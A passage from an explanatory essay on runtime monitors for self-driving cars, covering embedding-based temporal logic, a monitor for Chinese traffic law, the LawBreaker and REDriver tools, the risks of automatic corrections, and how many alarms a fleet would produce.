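These rules are easy to read, but "too close" is now a relation in the graph, so the program that builds the graph has to determine what distance is reasonable. The rules also depend on reliable tracking. If a lorry briefly hides the van and the tracker gives the van a new number when it reappears, the monitor treats it as a new vehicle and may miss the violation.

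Embedding Temporal Logic, described in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), replaces the predicate's definition with examples. A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and images with similar content usually get similar embeddings. The engineer supplies reference images of a situation, and the predicate is true when the current image's embedding is close enough to that of any reference image.

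In their example, a robot should never grasp an object, and the reference images show the object ungrasped. The distances over four frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold is 0.409. The predicate holds for the first three frames and fails on the fourth, when the robot grasps the object. The operators work as in LTL, so this one failure breaks the "always" rule.

The threshold is set from labelled recordings by one of two methods. The first balances false alarms against misses. The second limits misses by finding, for each recording, the largest distance at which the situation was still present. With 19 recordings and a permitted error of 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest of those distances. For a simulated car that had to reach a goal, the second method raised the share of goal moments that the monitor detected from 83% to 93%, while the share of detections that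 were correct fell from 87% to 79%. The limit on misses is guaranteed only if new recordings resemble the old ones, so a threshold set in summer may not work in snow.

In that simulation, the monitor matched a second monitor, which used the car's true position, more than 96% of the time. On recordings of real robot arms, it matched the correct labels 94% of the time, compared with 57% for a general-purpose vision-language model. The monitor also got the order of the steps right in four of five episodes. None of the tests involved road driving.

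An engineer might use this method for "a pedestrian is about to step out", which is easier to show than to define. But when the monitor flags a car, the only explanation it provides is that the image was 0.02 too far from the examples. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people can't fully interpret such predicates. The distance might reflect the pedestrian's posture or the wet road behind her. As with surprise measures, the rule's meaning depends on what a network has learned. Scene graphs are the better choice if someone has to justify the monitor's verdicts to a driver or a court.

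### A monitor for Chinese traffic law

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran the most complete test of a live monitor among these studies, in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*. They selected six articles from China's traffic regulations, covering speed, following distance, lane changes, driving on lane lines, traffic lights and left turns. Each rule has a trigger, which decides whether the rule applies, and a judgement of whether the car complies. The rules for larger manoeuvres reuse the results of rules for smaller ones, since overtaking includes changing lanes, which includes crossing a line.

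The 2022 version also used the car's planned manoeuvres, but the 2024 version uses only what the car has done, which suits a monitor meant to supply evidence to regulators.

Some of the articles are vague. A driver changing lanes must not "impede" others, for instance. Yu and colleagues took this to mean that the manoeuvre should neither risk a crash nor make anyone else change what they are doing. They counted another driver as affected if that driver braked at 0.7 m/s² or more, or left the normal range of positions within the lane. They then fitted thresholds to recorded traffic:

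| Vague term | What the monitor flags |
|---|---|
| Driving on the dividing line | More than 6 seconds on the line |
| Impeding the vehicle in front | Less than 1.8 seconds from hitting it when the lane change begins |
| Impeding the vehicle behind in the new lane | A gap of 13.6 − 3.4 × Δv metres or less |
| Interfering with oncoming traffic when turning left | Reaching the crossing point 3.4 seconds or less before the oncoming car |

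Δv is the ego vehicle's speed minus the speed of the car behind, in m/s, and the required gap is never below 0 or above 50 m. If the car behind is 5 m/s faster, the required gap is 30.6 m. If both cars have the same speed, 13.6 m is enough whether they are doing 30 or 130 km/h. This seems much too lenient at high speed, and probably reflects the congested motorways where drones recorded the data. A fitted value of 3.4 seconds appears in two of the rules, which is weak evidence for the conclusion Yu and colleagues draw from it, that people accept the same time difference everywhere.

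They ran the monitor on every vehicle in drone recordings from four motorways and four city junctions:

| Rule | Vehicles checked | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum speed | 18,953 | 95.06% |
| Following distance | 18,261 | 84.46% |
| Changing lanes without impeding others | 3,729 | 19.25% |
| Traffic lights | 12,994 | 9.91% |
| Not driving on the line | 4,181 | 4.04% |
| Giving way when turning left | 5,467 | 1.85% |

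The rules for which the law gives exact numbers produced the least sensible results. The monitor flagged one car for driving at 55.5 km/h in a lane with a 100 km/h minimum, and for following at 19.7 m when the minimum was 50 m. Hardly anyone could have obeyed either rule in slow, heavy traffic. The 2022 paper suggested a later step to cancel such violations after considering the surrounding traffic.

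The lane-change rule has a different problem, which is that most of its alarms were false. Yu and colleagues designed the monitor for enforcement and so wanted few false alarms, yet they chose a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 24%. In 767 lane changes, it produced 160 false alarms and missed 8 violations. They identified 33 drivers who were clearly affected. If those were the only violations, 25 alarms were correct, but the 24% rate fits better with about 100 violations, or 92 correct alarms. For left turns they chose the opposite balance, with 9 false alarms and 42 missed violations.

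Finally, they installed the monitor in a self-driving lorry on a closed test road and staged three violations. The monitor detected all three and needed about 1.3 milliseconds per calculation, so speed is not an obstacle. In one test the lorry began driving along a lane line at 30 seconds, and the monitor reported it at 36 seconds, as the rule requires. The lorry broke a rule in every test, so the tests can't show how often the monitor would raise an alarm during good driving.

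### After the alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to log it. The log should include the sensor data as well as the verdict. If it records only "braked at 3 m/s², no pedestrian", a reviewer can't tell whether the car failed to detect a pedestrian.

Developers can also look for violations before a car reaches the road. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) built *LawBreaker*, which searches a simulator for situations that make driving software break traffic laws. It first lists the ways to break a formula. For example, "always, if a or b, then c" is broken when a occurs without c, or b without c. It then varies the traffic, pedestrians and weather, keeps the situations whose robustness is closest to a violation, and varies those again.

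Sun and colleagues tested two versions of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. They found violations of 14 Chinese traffic laws, and 173 of the test cases also caused accidents. On average, their search found 16 to 25 of the 82 possible kinds of violation, depending on the scenario and the software version, which was only somewhat better than the 15 to 24 that random tests found.

A collision test would miss some of these faults. Apollo sometimes stayed still at a green light, or hesitated at a yellow light for so long that it crossed on red. In one case it failed to make a necessary lane change and kept driving in a loop without reaching its destination. The simulator gave Apollo the true positions of everything around it, so the faults were in its decisions, not its sensors.

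A program can also intervene during the drive. *REDriver*, by Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), checks the path that Apollo plans to take. If the path is close to breaking a rule, REDriver looks for the change that increases robustness the most while altering the plan the least. It then checks the steering and braking commands. Sun and colleagues report that REDriver made violations significantly less likely in situations where Apollo had broken Chinese traffic laws, and that it took little time to run and seldom intervened.

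### Corrections that make things worse

The smallest change to a plan isn't always the one that least surprises other drivers. LawBreaker's rule for yellow lights applies when the stop line is within 3.5 m ahead, and requires the car to come almost to a halt within three time steps. Suppose each step lasts a second and the light changes when a car travelling at 14 m/s is 3.5 m from the line. Stopping before the line would take braking of 28 m/s², which no ordinary car can manage. The car can still satisfy the rule by braking at about 4.7 m/s² and stopping nearly 18 m past the line, possibly in the middle of the junction. Most drivers would carry on, as the driver behind would expect.

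A rule like this causes a false alarm when the monitor only writes to a log, but it could cause a crash if a program enforces it.

Sensor errors also become more dangerous when a program enforces the rules. In the example with the woman 25 m ahead, the monitor missed her and flagged the braking as unjustified. A program that enforced the braking rule would reduce the braking from 3 to 2 m/s², and the car would hit her at 6.6 m/s instead of stopping in time. REDriver assumes accurate sensor data, so its results don't cover this case.

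An engineer could forbid corrections that weaken braking, but a correction that adds braking can also be dangerous if another car is close behind. It would be safer to check each corrected plan against all the rules, including the one on braking, and against a measure of how much it would surprise the driver behind. If no correction passes, it may be better to keep the original plan and log the violation, unless a collision is likely.

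### Alarms from a fleet

Even a monitor that only keeps a log can produce more alarms than anyone can review. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 changes lanes in front of another vehicle 20 times a day, for a daily total of 20,000 lane changes. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of these lane changes is bad and that the monitor catches all 20 bad ones.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are correct |
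|---|---|---|
| 24% | 4,795 | 0.4% |
| 6% | 1,199 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 200 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 50% |

The top row uses the rate that Yu and colleagues accepted for lane changes. If each alarm takes two minutes to review, 20 people would have to work eight hours a day to review the false ones alone. Yu and colleagues accepted the 6% rate for left turns.

Rates per moment can be even more misleading. The figure for unnecessary braking is only 0.02%, but 1,000 cars driving eight hours a day produce 144 million steps of a fifth of a second, and 0.02% of that is 28,800 steps. If each incident lasts 2 seconds, or ten steps, the monitor reports 2,880 incidents a day, almost three per car.

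Reviewers could start with the most serious alarms, as measured by robustness. For two cars at the same speed, a cut-in that leaves a gap of 8 m breaks the Chinese rule by 5.6 m. If the detector falsely reports a car 1 m behind the ego vehicle, the monitor records a 12.6 m violation, so the sensor error ranks above the cut-in.
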